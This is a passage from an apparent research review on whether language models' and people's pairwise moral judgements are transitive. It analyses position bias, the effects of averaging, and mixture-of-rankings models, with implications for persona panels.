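*P* is above one half exactly when *x* has the higher severity, so the fitted preferences always form a ranking. This is a reasonable way to measure how much each foundation matters, but a researcher looking for a majority cycle would have to check the raw choices.

Psychologists often pool participants because each one gives only a few answers, and *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives the Condorcet paradox as the classic example of how that can mislead. The best-documented dispute about pooling and irrationality, however, is about pooling types of trial rather than people. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, reported intransitive choices in a perceptual task. Davis-Stober and colleagues objected that the violations could come from aggregating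 over different types of trial. Averaging can have this effect, since the two respondents in the previous section whose averaged probabilities formed a cycle could just as well be one person with a different ranking in each of two types of trial. In their *Reply to Davis-Stober et al.*, Tsetsos and colleagues called the critics' analysis misleading and presented further evidence for their original findings, so there is no agreement that aggregation produced the violations.

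The lottery experiment shows that testing people one at a time can also produce false alarms. Kalenscher and colleagues scored 30 participants on an index of intransitivity and classified 18 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues argued that the index was not based on a model of choice. In their reanalysis, a model that allows cycles fitted best for only six of the 18, a transitive model fitted best for three, and the evidence for the other nine was too weak to decide. A model that allows cycles also fitted best for one person who had scored below the index's cut-off. That model describes people who compare options on one feature first, such as the chance of winning, and consider the next only if the options are nearly equal on the first. Such a person can choose the bigger prize each time the probability drops slightly, yet still prefer the first lottery to the last when comparing them directly.

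A persona panel carries both risks, so researchers should judge each persona by an explicit model of choice. They should also analyze different wordings and stories separately until they have checked that pooling them does not create the result.

### How well people agree with themselves a week later

A person whose judgements are transitive within one experiment may still answer differently a week later. In a three-wave online study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which the death of one person would save five. They rated each dilemma on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

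The correlation between the two sessions averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across dilemmas. On a typical dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating. About 14% crossed the midpoint, moving an average of 3.6 points. Another 6% moved onto the midpoint and 5% moved off it.

Few of these changes look like the result of reflection. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only 17% of the changes between the first two sessions. The researchers also analysed answers from a third session for 241 participants, and the odds of changing a rating were about three times as high for people who had already changed it once. Some people seem to be undecided about a particular dilemma and to switch sides from week to week.

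These figures limit how well any simulation can do. A simulation that copied a person's answers from last week would correlate at 0.66 with this week's. One that knew the person's settled view could do better, because only this week's answers would contain noise. If each week's answers are the settled view plus independent noise, the ceiling is the square root of 0.66, or about 0.81. Leaving aside neutral answers, people switched sides of the midpoint 14% of the time, which puts the ceiling for predicting a person's side between 86% and 92%. It is 86% if a few people are completely torn and 92% if everyone wavers equally. A persona that exceeded these ceilings on one session's answers would also be reproducing that session's noise.

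The ceiling depends on the material and on keeping the form of the question fixed. Retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate general moral statements, have ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people can reverse their judgment of which of two actions is morally worse when the researcher asks in a different but logically equivalent way. A persona that compares wrongs in pairs therefore needs human data from paired comparisons.

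People's answers also vary within a single session. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had 80 psychology students answer a version of the questionnaire six times in under half an hour. After excluding 14 who failed the attention checks, they found that answers varied from round to round, though notably less than from person to person. The best-fitting statistical model had two sources of variation, one that moved answers about harm and fairness together and one that did the same for loyalty, authority and purity. So some of the variation in a person's answers may come from a shift in outlook that affects several answers at once. If a persona starts a new conversation for every question, such a shift can't carry over from one answer to the next, even if its answers vary at the right average rate.

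There is less reason to copy a particular individual's apparent consistency. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found, across eight datasets with over 1,600 participants, that measures of how rational people's choices are have low reliability, so someone who scores as highly consistent in one session may not in the next.

### How much 28 passes can prove

Given enough repeats, the passes rule out the possibility that all 28 people had strong but unrelated leanings on the 21 pairs. Someone with such leanings would fit a ranking only about once in 416 cases, so 28 such people would practically never all pass.

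A few cycles in otherwise orderly preferences are much harder to rule out. Suppose a person has a cycle among three wrongs and follows each of its three links 75% of the time. A researcher can reject the weak utility model only if all three links are clearly above one half, because a tie on any one of them would make the preferences fit a ranking. With 20 repeats per pair, as in the lottery experiment, and the usual 5% significance level, at least 15 of the 20 answers on every link must follow the cycle. The person would reach 15 on a given link 62% of the time but on all three only 24% of the time, so the test would usually miss the cycle.

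The small sample adds to the problem. Even with a perfect test and a random sample, finding no failures among 28 people would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to one in ten in the population. If the test caught only a quarter of the people with cycles, the limit would rise to about four in ten. Repeating the choices more often can reveal cycles that a short experiment would miss. In one gambling experiment, 22 people faced each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most were transitive, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen of the 22 seemed to change their preferences during the experiment, which breaks the usual assumption that repeated answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities.

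Pooling may also have made the moral test easier to pass. Wasson and colleagues cite the 28-person study as an example of research that aggregates responses across items, conditions or blocks. If a person's repeats used different stories for the same principle, the averaged choices could pass the test of the random utility model even if the choices about each set of stories would have failed. This happened with Google's Gemini, one of the five language models that Wasson and colleagues tested. If the people's choices were pooled this way, a persona that sees a single set of stories would face a harder test than they did.

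The ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, may reflect what happened in each story as much as the principles. Human raters had scored every violation of physical care in Wasson and colleagues' stories as more serious than the loyalty violation beside it. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* offers encouraging evidence, but it draws its conclusion from 21 war scenarios in which people decided how many civilians should be sacrificed. Those judgements trade off numbers of lives, whereas a person comparing a disloyal ambassador with a cruel boy has no common unit to count.

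## Five models tested without personas

A researcher needs to know how consistent a language model's moral choices are without personas before giving it a thousand of them. Wasson and colleagues tested this in five models, using the same seven principles as the study of 28 people. All 28 people had passed the two looser tests, and the models did much worse. Part of that gap comes from how exactly a researcher can measure a model. Averaging a model's answers also produced a tidy moral ranking that can be missing from every separate set of its answers.

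### Six sets of stories in two orders

The stories come from a published collection in which about 30 people rated how wrong each one was. Wasson and colleagues arranged them in six blocks of decreasing severity, with one story per principle in each block. In the most severe block, a man stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people (liberty), and a woman sprays graffiti on the steps of a courthouse (authority). In the mildest block, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, and a woman refuses to stand when the judge walks in.

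Each block makes 21 pairs. Each model received every pair in both orders, for a total of 252 prompts. The 21 probabilities from one block in one order make up a choice set, so each model has 12 choice sets and the study has 60.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In every model, the tokens "1" and "2" together averaged at least 98% of the probability, so refusals and answers such as "both" hardly affected the results.

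### How many choice sets fit

The first three columns of figures give how many of each model's 12 choice sets passed each test. The last column counts the cycles among three wrongs that Wasson and colleagues list for the failing sets, out of 420 possible groups of three per model.

| Model | Weak utility | Strict version | Random utility | Cycles of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
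| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

No model passed any of the tests in all 12 sets. Still, 36 passes on the weak utility model are far more than random choices would produce. Most failing sets contained only one or two cycles, and fewer than 2% of all triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for random choices. Models are sometimes less consistent in pairwise comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which had models judge long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

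The low score on the random utility model needs more careful interpretation, because the test is very demanding when a respondent is nearly certain. Suppose a language model judges *x* worse than *y* with probability 0.99 and *y* worse than *z* with probability 0.99. The random utility model then requires a probability of at least 0.98 that *x* is worse than *z*. A language model that gives 0.95 fails, though it would hardly be confused. Something like this must have happened in the study, because GPT-5.2 passed the strict test in six sets but the random utility test in only five, and the one Llama 4 set that passed the strict test failed the random utility test.

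An experiment on people could not detect such a failure, because it has to allow for sampling error. With 20 repeats of each pair, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 would usually both produce 19 or 20 choices out of 20. Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly and had to allow only for rounding. The contrast between the models' 13 passes in 60 and people's 28 in 28 therefore overstates how much less coherent the models are. The weak utility model gives a fairer comparison, and the language models still failed it 24 times.

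### What happened when the order was reversed

Swapping the order of the two stories in every pair changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, although it should have changed nothing. It changed whether the choices fitted the weak utility model in eight combinations, and whether they fitted the random utility model in five.

The figure of 26 includes both slight changes and near-total reversals. Where a model produced a ranking in both orders, the two rankings can be compared across 21 pairs. GPT-5.2 produced both rankings in five blocks, and at most two pairs changed direction in any of them. DeepSeek produced both in four blocks, with one to three changes in each. For the other three models, most pairs changed direction. Llama 4 produced both rankings in only one block, with 20 changes. Gemini had 17 and 20 changes in its two blocks,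 and Grok had 18 and 20.

When a verdict changes direction after a swap, the model has favoured the same number both times. In its blocks with 20 changes, the story's content decided one pair and its position decided the rest. Grok's answers to the most severe block show that a habit of favouring one position can look like a firm moral ranking. In one order, Grok ranked the man who keeps his wife at home as the worst and the ambassador who jokes about Americans as the least bad. In the other order, the ambassador was the worst and the husband the least bad. This second ranking was Grok's only one to pass the strict test, which required a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and it also passed the random utility test.

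Other researchers had found the problem in older models. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models* (2024) reports both a strong bias towards one position and poor transitivity. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave a small Llama 2 model 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another, and changed only the presentation. When they listed "Case 2" before "Case 1", the model strongly favoured whichever option was labelled "Case 1". When they relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

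That experiment separates a preference for certain labels from a preference for certain positions in the list. Swapping the stories in the five-model study cannot separate them, because the story that moves to the top also gets the number 1. For a persona study, the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since random labels help only with the label preference.

Two choice sets from GPT-5.2 and two from DeepSeek failed because both models' choices formed a cycle among the same three stories in both orders. In these stories, all from the second most severe block, a staff member talks loudly through a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 produced no other cycles in the study.

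### The ranking that appeared after averaging

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before describing its values. Wasson and colleagues tested the effect of this by averaging each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and repeating the weak utility and random utility tests. Four of the five models now passed both, and their rankings were similar.

| Model | Averaged ranking, from worst to least bad |
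|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek | physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Grok | physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |

Most of the 28 people also put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini failed the random utility test in all 12 of its separate sets, and the other three models failed it in more than half of theirs. Someone who saw only the averages would miss these failures and could conclude that four models from four companies share a rational and rather human hierarchy of values.

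Wasson and colleagues add that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok don't match the ranking from any of those models' separate choice sets. Their detailed results support this for DeepSeek and Grok, and show the same for Gemini, but contradict it for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block in both orders, though it differs from its rankings in the other blocks.

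The study calls the averaged structure illusory. That is right if it means that a model doesn't apply this ranking when it makes a particular choice. But the word may be too strong for what is left after averaging over order. This averaging is a standard way to cancel a model's habit of choosing by position, and any preference that remains could be a real leaning towards some stories.

Even so, the leaning may not be about moral principles. Averaged over the six blocks, human raters scored the physical care and sanctity stories as the most wrong, at about 3.1 on the five-point scale, and the authority and loyalty stories as the least wrong, at 2.5 and 2.1. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini has the same top two and bottom two. A model could produce much the same hierarchy by judging only how bad each story sounds, without weighing one principle against another.

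### Why averaging can create a fit but not destroy one

The inequality for the random utility model has a lower limit as well as an upper one:

$$0 \le P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

The middle expression for an average of two choice sets is the average of their two values, so if both values lie between 0 and 1, the average does too. The average can also pass when both sets fail. For example, the probabilities (1, 1, 1/2) and (0, 0, 1/2) for $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz})$ give values of 1.5 and −0.5, but their average, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), gives 0.5.

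Seven wrongs bring further conditions, but the argument carries over. If two choice sets both fit, each is a mixture of rankings, with weights $\lambda_R$ in one and $\mu_R$ in the other. Their average probabilities are then

$$\frac{P_{xy} + Q_{xy}}{2} = \sum_{R:\; x \text{ above } y} \frac{\lambda_R + \mu_R}{2}.$$

The new weights are never negative and still add up to 1, so the average is also a mixture of rankings. Geometrically, the probabilities that fit the model form a convex region: a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Averaging can also turn probabilities that don't fit the model into ones that do, because two points on opposite sides of the region may have a midpoint inside it.

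By contrast, averaging respondents who each fit the weak utility model can produce probabilities that violate it. The probabilities that agree with one particular ranking form a convex region, but the model accepts any of the 5,040 rankings, and a line between two rankings' regions can pass through probabilities that form a cycle. This happened in the earlier example, where two consistent respondents had averages that formed a cycle. Averaging can also turn cycles into a consistent ranking. The probabilities (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) form cycles in opposite directions, but their average, (0.4, 0.55, 0.65), fits the ranking *yxz*.

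Order effects make such accidental fits likely, because a model that always favors the option in one position averages one half on every pair across the two orders. The near-total reversals in Gemini's answers probably explain much of its change from no passes to a pass.

The same problem affects an earlier benchmark with a much more favorable result. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between money gambles. It used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and chances, and ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. Only 11 of 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.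 Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt wrote the chance of winning as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

Song and colleagues added the two option orders together before testing. A language model that always chose "Gamble 1" would therefore have scored 10 out of 20 on every pair, in the middle of the region that the random utility model allows. The random utility model was the best fit for most of the choice sets, particularly for the versions without extra training, so some of the apparent rationality may be position bias that cancelled out. The benchmark did keep the six formats separate, so its researchers could see that a dollar sign mattered.

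### The voting paradox in reverse

In these models, the pooled probabilities formed one ranking, which hid the cycles or conflicting rankings in separate choice sets. Pooling misleads in the opposite way in the voting paradox, where every respondent has a ranking but the pooled verdicts form a cycle.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, point out that economists who study demand read a choice probability as the share of a population that prefers one option, while psychologists read the same probability as the variability of one person's choices. Convexity holds under both readings. Any crowd of consistent respondents therefore passes the random utility test, including the earlier crowd of three with the rankings HCD, CDH and DHC, even though its majority preferences form a cycle.

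If pooled data fail a test, at least one of the pooled sets must have failed it too, but the pooled data can pass even when every set fails, as happened with Gemini.

Llama 4 was the exception, and it resembles the voting paradox more closely. Its averaged choices failed both looser tests and contained at least 11 cycles among the 35 triples. Coin tosses would produce 8.75 cycles on average, so pooling made the model look less orderly than chance. None of its separate sets of choices had more than five cycles, and four had none. Its reversals probably cancelled out in the average, leaving probabilities close to one half, so that small remaining differences decided the direction of each pair.

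### What to measure before adding personas

A persona study should first test its pairs on the model without a persona, in both orders. If 20 of the 21 verdicts depend on which option comes first, as they did for three of these models in some blocks, a persona may change the answers without giving them any moral content. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek look like better candidates, though GPT-5.2's rankings are already firm without a persona, so it may produce much the same ranking for a thousand different personas.

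The researcher should test each persona separately in each order, wording and set of stories before averaging the results. If the researcher averages first, 1,000 personas that choose answers only by position could all pass the random utility test. Averaging first would also hide the difference when a persona has one sensible ranking for severe stories and another for trivial ones.

The cycle among the rude staff member, the insulting boy and the disloyal general would make a good test case for a panel because it appears in two models, in both orders, and needs only three pairs to test.

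### Limits of the five-model test

All five models answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues assume that the probability of the first token represents the model's preference, and they cite work in which models reached different conclusions when allowed to elaborate. Deliberation might well help. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found that models widely violate the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, but comply substantially better when they use more reasoning tokens. It is unclear whether this improvement extends to moral choices.

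Human ratings of the seven stories within a block also differ, by up to 0.9 to 1.4 points depending on the block. This weakens any claim about which principle a model puts first, but it doesn't invalidate the tests for cycles, which need only seven fixed options. Wasson and colleagues also didn't check that the models shared the human ratings. In the mildest block, the sanctity story is about a gay man in a bar who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. Human raters rated it the second most serious of the seven, whereas GPT-5.2 placed it last in one order and second to last in the other. That may reflect a refusal to treat the man's behaviour as wrong rather than a low regard for sanctity.

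The test left out Anthropic's Claude models, whose token probabilities are not available to researchers. Its results describe the models as they were between late January and mid-April 2026, and newer ones have appeared since. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), dated 30 April, already used GPT-5.4. Anyone who builds a persona panel on a newer model will have to measure that model's order effects and cycles.

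## Explaining a model's cycles by several hidden rankings

Chawla and colleagues argue that a model has several consistent rankings, a "parliament of thoughts", and that its cycles arise because different rankings decide different answers. On this view, a model contains something like a panel of respondents before anyone writes a persona prompt, and the prompt might work by selecting one of them. The study gives good evidence that one scale plus simple random noise can't explain the models' choices, but it is much less certain that several scales can.

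### Fifty pedestrians, two at a time

The moral questions come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Chawla and colleagues used only dilemmas with one pedestrian on each side. Each pedestrian combines a type of person, such as an executive or an old woman, with the state of the crossing signal, if there is one, so the same executive can cross legally in one dilemma and illegally in another. They chose 50 of these combinations, which make 1,225 pairs, and asked which person should be sacrificed.

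Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models every pair in four wordings and both orders, and repeated each of these eight conditions several times with random letters as labels. They counted the answers instead of reading token probabilities, and they let reasoning models reason before answering. Two of the four wordings open with a role-play line. In a parallel task about jokes, for example, this line tells the model it is a professional comedian. The line stays the same for every pair, so it doesn't create a panel of different respondents.

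The models also compared the populations of American cities and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. Both comparisons have a correct ranking, so they are a useful check on any claim that several rankings reflect several moral outlooks.

### What one noisy score allows

The usual explanation for inconsistent choices gives each option *x* a hidden score $\theta_x$. At every comparison, random noise shifts both scores a little, and the option with the higher total wins. If the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose *x* scores above *y* and *y* above *z*. The gap between *x* and *z* is the sum of the other two gaps, so *x* must beat *z* at least as often as it beats *y*, and at least as often as *y* beats *z*:

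$$P_{xz} \ge \max(P_{xy}, P_{yz}) \quad \text{whenever } P_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } P_{yz} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than the weak utility model, which requires only that $P_{xz}$ be at least one half. The values (0.80, 0.70, 0.75) for $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz})$ fit the ranking *xyz* but violate the stricter condition because $P_{xz}$ is 0.05 below $P_{xy}$.

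Sampled answers will sometimes fall short by chance, so Chawla and colleagues needed to know how large a shortfall to expect. They ordered the options by average win rate and calculated the mean shortfall over all sets of three. They then fitted a curve in which the chance of winning can only rise with the difference between two options' average win rates, simulated 1,000 data sets from it, and measured the shortfall in each. The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain for nearly every combination of model and task, and this held within each wording and order.

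On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess in a single condition ranged from 0.026 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B. GPT-OSS also produced the worst cycle, in which it would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Most of the evidence isn't of that kind, however. Chawla and colleagues describe the choices as "significantly intransitive" in every condition, but choices can depart from a single-score model without forming a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains the difference by splitting the strength of each preference into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic remainder. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The preference for *x* over *y* then has strength 1, *y* over *z* has strength 1, and *x* over *z* has strength 2. A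 cyclic remainder of size *c* adds *c* to the first two and subtracts it from the third. Any *c* other than zero violates the single-score model, but *z* beats *x* only if *c* is greater than 2.

The test rules out a single scale with the same kind of noise everywhere. This result needs a small qualification, because average win rates are an imperfect stand-in for hidden scores when the scores are widely spread. A model could still have one ranking and be unusually inconsistent on certain pairs.

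### Two meanings of "random utility"

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model can explain the choices, but they use the term only for models that give each option one fixed score plus independent, identically distributed noise. Wasson and colleagues use the general definition, which is much broader. It lets the options' momentary values vary together in any way, as long as there are no ties, which makes the model equivalent to a mixture of rankings.

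Makhijani and Ugander illustrate the difference between the two with a set of four dice, three of which are enough here. Die *x* has four 4s and two 0s, die *y* has six 3s, and die *z* has two 6s and four 2s. *x* beats *y* in 2/3 of throws, *y* beats *z* in 2/3, and *z* beats *x* in 5/9. The dice form a cycle, although each throw of all three produces a ranking. The ranking is *xyz* with probability 4/9, *zxy* and *yzx* with probability 2/9 each, and *zyx* with probability 1/9.

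The dice are independent, but their numbers are spread differently, so the noise isn't identical. They violate strong stochastic transitivity but still fit the general random utility model. The same is true of the explanation Chawla and colleagues prefer, so they reject a narrow kind of random utility model in favour of another random utility model.

### Building the mixture

Their model adds two things to the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that *x* beats *y* rises smoothly with the gap between their scores.

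The first is a coin toss. Language models sometimes refuse to choose between two lives, or state that they are picking at random. The model therefore assumes that a fair coin decides the answer with probability $\alpha$ and that the scores decide it otherwise. The second is a set of *K* components, each with its own scores and its own $\alpha$. Before each answer, component *k* is drawn with probability $\pi_k$. The overall probability is then

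$$P_{xy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{xk} - \theta_{yk})}} \right].$$

The three respondents from the voting paradox, HCD, CDH and DHC, can be treated as three equally likely components with very large gaps between scores. Without coin tosses, each link of the cycle has a probability of 2/3. If 10% of the answers come from coin tosses, that probability drops to 0.05 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65, which is still above 1/2, so the cycle remains.

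Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five components and used a prior that favours fewer. They summarise each result as an effective number of rankings, the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big).$$

The effective number is exactly 2 for two equal components and about 1.4 for weights of 90% and 10%. The table lists it for three of the tasks, along with each model's excess shortfall on the moral dilemmas.

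| Respondent | Rankings, moral dilemmas | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas | Rankings, city populations | Rankings, half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Human data | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
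| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fits for Qwen 2.5 on the dilemmas and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives converged poorly, so those two figures are shaky. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the cap of five, which may mean that the model has more than five rankings or that its answers have no structure that five rankings can capture. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it recovered five components less accurately than one, and it failed when the answers were mostly coin tosses.

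Gemma 4 31B is the most awkward entry. On the moral dilemmas, it failed the single-score test in all eight conditions, yet the mixture used only one of the five available components, so hidden rankings explain none of its inconsistency. OLMo on half-lives is a more extreme case, with one component and an excess shortfall of 0.077. Across the seven models, those with larger shortfalls on the dilemmas don't tend to have more rankings. GPT-OSS has the smallest shortfall and the second-highest number of rankings. If several hidden rankings were the main cause of the inconsistency, the shortfall and the number of rankings should be more closely related.

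### Confusion can look like pluralism

Four of the seven models have more than one effective ranking of half-lives, and four have more than two effective rankings of city populations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, places Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st out of 50 in its dominant component and third in two others. These rankings disagree about facts, so the disagreement isn't evidence that the models hold plural values.

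Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items, and keep the term value pluralism for the moral dilemmas and the jokes. The distinction is sensible, but the same statistical fit produces both results, so a reader has to tell them apart by their content. DeepSeek's answers about executives could reflect confusion as much as its answers about Denver do.

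One way to decide is to check whether the components make moral sense. Gemma 4's single ranking does, since it favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Gemma 3's two rankings don't separate as neatly. One favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the components have no independent support and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

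They also note that correlated noise can mimic several rankings. For example, a model might use a single scale but give age more weight in some answers than in others, which would shift every old character's score at once. A two-component mixture might describe this as one ranking that protects the old and another that doesn't, although the weight on age varies by degrees and the model has no separate parts.

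### The human components are not groups of people

The human data yielded three components. The largest (59%) has a correlation of 0.68 with Gemma 4's ranking. The second (26%) reverses much of that ranking, placing doctors and executives who obey the law above children and pregnant women. The third (15%) is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking. The second component's share does not by itself show that about a quarter of people protect the powerful.

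The 26% is a share of judgements, and the data can't show how those judgements are divided among participants. Chawla and colleagues pooled the comparisons from the Moral Machine and kept only the number of times each character was chosen over each other character. Their formula draws a new component for every comparison and doesn't include who made it. The fit would be the same whether a quarter of the participants always protected status or every participant did so about a quarter of the time.

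The difference matters when comparing a persona panel with a human population. If the components are people, 59% of the panel's personas should have one firm ranking and 26% another. If the components are moods, every persona should vary in the same way. Deciding which is true would require records of which person gave which answers.

### Predicting pairs that the model hasn't seen

A mixture with five components has about five times as many free parameters as a single scale, so it will nearly always fit the data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. They divided the pairs at random into five groups, fitted each model to four and predicted the choices in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. They included both a plain Bradley-Terry model and one with coin tosses, so that any improvement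 due to the coin tosses wouldn't be attributed to the extra rankings.

In most cases the mixture predicted the missing pairs at least as well as the single scales, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. These predictions are the study's best evidence that the mixture was not merely overfitting, since a component that only described noise in some pairs would not help predict others.

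The effective number of rankings doesn't reliably indicate how much they help. Chawla and colleagues also say the gains were small for jokes and populations because the models had close to one ranking there, but their own figures show more than 1.6 effective rankings of jokes for five of the seven models, and 4.86 of populations for OLMo.

Both rival models in this test had only one scale, so the mixture wasn't compared with other explanations for cycles, such as options that differ on several features. Makhijani and Ugander review one such model, Blade-Chest, which describes each option by two sets of numbers, roughly one for attack and one for defence. An option can then beat a second and lose to a third because of how their strengths and weaknesses match up. Blade-Chest would also predict held-out cycles, without any hidden rankings.

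### Why a mixture can't fit most of the other models' choices

The results of the five-model test seem to contradict this study, because 47 of the test's 60 choice sets fitted no mixture of rankings. A single Bradley-Terry component is already a mixture of rankings, since adding a suitable random shift to each option's score and ranking the options by the shifted scores reproduces the formula's probabilities. Coin tosses are also a mixture of rankings, and so is any weighted combination of such mixtures. So no model of the kind Chawla and colleagues propose could reproduce those 47 choice sets exactly, whatever the value of *K*.

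The two results can both be right, because "exactly" is a strict requirement. Choices with probabilities of (0.99, 0.99, 0.95), for example, fail the exact test, but a mixture can produce (0.98, 0.98, 0.96), which is 0.01 away on each pair. That mixture would score almost perfectly on a test of prediction. Wasson and colleagues report whether each set passed, but not how far the failing sets missed. They have published the probabilities, so anyone could calculate the distance from each set to the nearest mixture. If the distances are mostly around 0.01, hidden rankings remain a good approximation, but if they are around 0.2, the explanation is doubtful for those models.

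Another difference is that Chawla and colleagues ran the single-score test within each condition but fitted the mixture to counts pooled from all eight. Pooling makes a mixture easier to fit, and some of its components may only reflect differences between the prompts. For example, a model that uses one ranking with the role-play line and another without it would appear to mix the two. A habit of picking the first option would average out to 50–50 and could be mistaken for random choice.

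Reasoning may matter too. A model that writes out its thoughts might settle on one consideration in one run, such as protecting the young, and on another in the next, such as obedience to the law, and answer accordingly. Each answer would then come from one of several outlooks, which can't happen in this way when the answer is the first token. The running times are weak evidence for this. Three models took between 11 and 89 hours to complete the four tasks, probably because they reasoned at length, while the other four took less than two hours. The three slow models also have the highest numbers of rankings on the moral dilemmas. But the pattern doesn't hold for the factual questions, and seven models are too few to establish whether it is real.

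The last possibility is that the model has several hidden rankings but combines them in some way other than a lottery. In this study's parliament, a single component decides each answer. If a majority vote of several noisy scales decided each answer instead, the result would be the majority model of Makhijani and Ugander, which can produce cycles too strong for any mixture. A set of choices that fits no mixture is therefore evidence against a lottery among rankings, but the model could still combine several rankings by majority.

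The 50 pedestrians form 19,600 sets of three, and the existing counts are enough to test each set against the inequality for the general random utility model, allowing for sampling error. Clear violations would show that the mixture is wrong for these models too, even if it predicts well.

### Does a hidden ranking belong to a respondent?

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the simulator view, on which a model can produce a vast range of characters after its initial training on text. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a related argument by Andreas that such a model learns to represent the people who wrote the text, and that a prompt narrows it down to one of them. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives a special place to one character, the helpful assistant that later training creates. If that character answers whenever the prompt names no other, a model without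 a persona prompt should have close to one ranking. Gemma 4's moral choices fit this prediction, but DeepSeek's don't, and neither do Gemma 4's choices among jokes, which give 3.12 effective rankings.

Even a perfect mixture fit wouldn't show that a model contains several respondents, because psychologists also fit mixtures of rankings to individual people. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, the mixture describes one participant whose ranking can change from one moment to the next, and the 28 people who judged moral violations were also best described as mixtures. Song and colleagues, who apply the same mixture model to language models, say they don't aim to recover a cognitive process. Chawla and colleagues similarly say only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings.

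A respondent persists from one answer to the next. *Where is the Mind?* reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that can be recognised again, but a component in the mixture lasts for only one answer, and nothing in the data links it to the next.

### What a persona prompt could test

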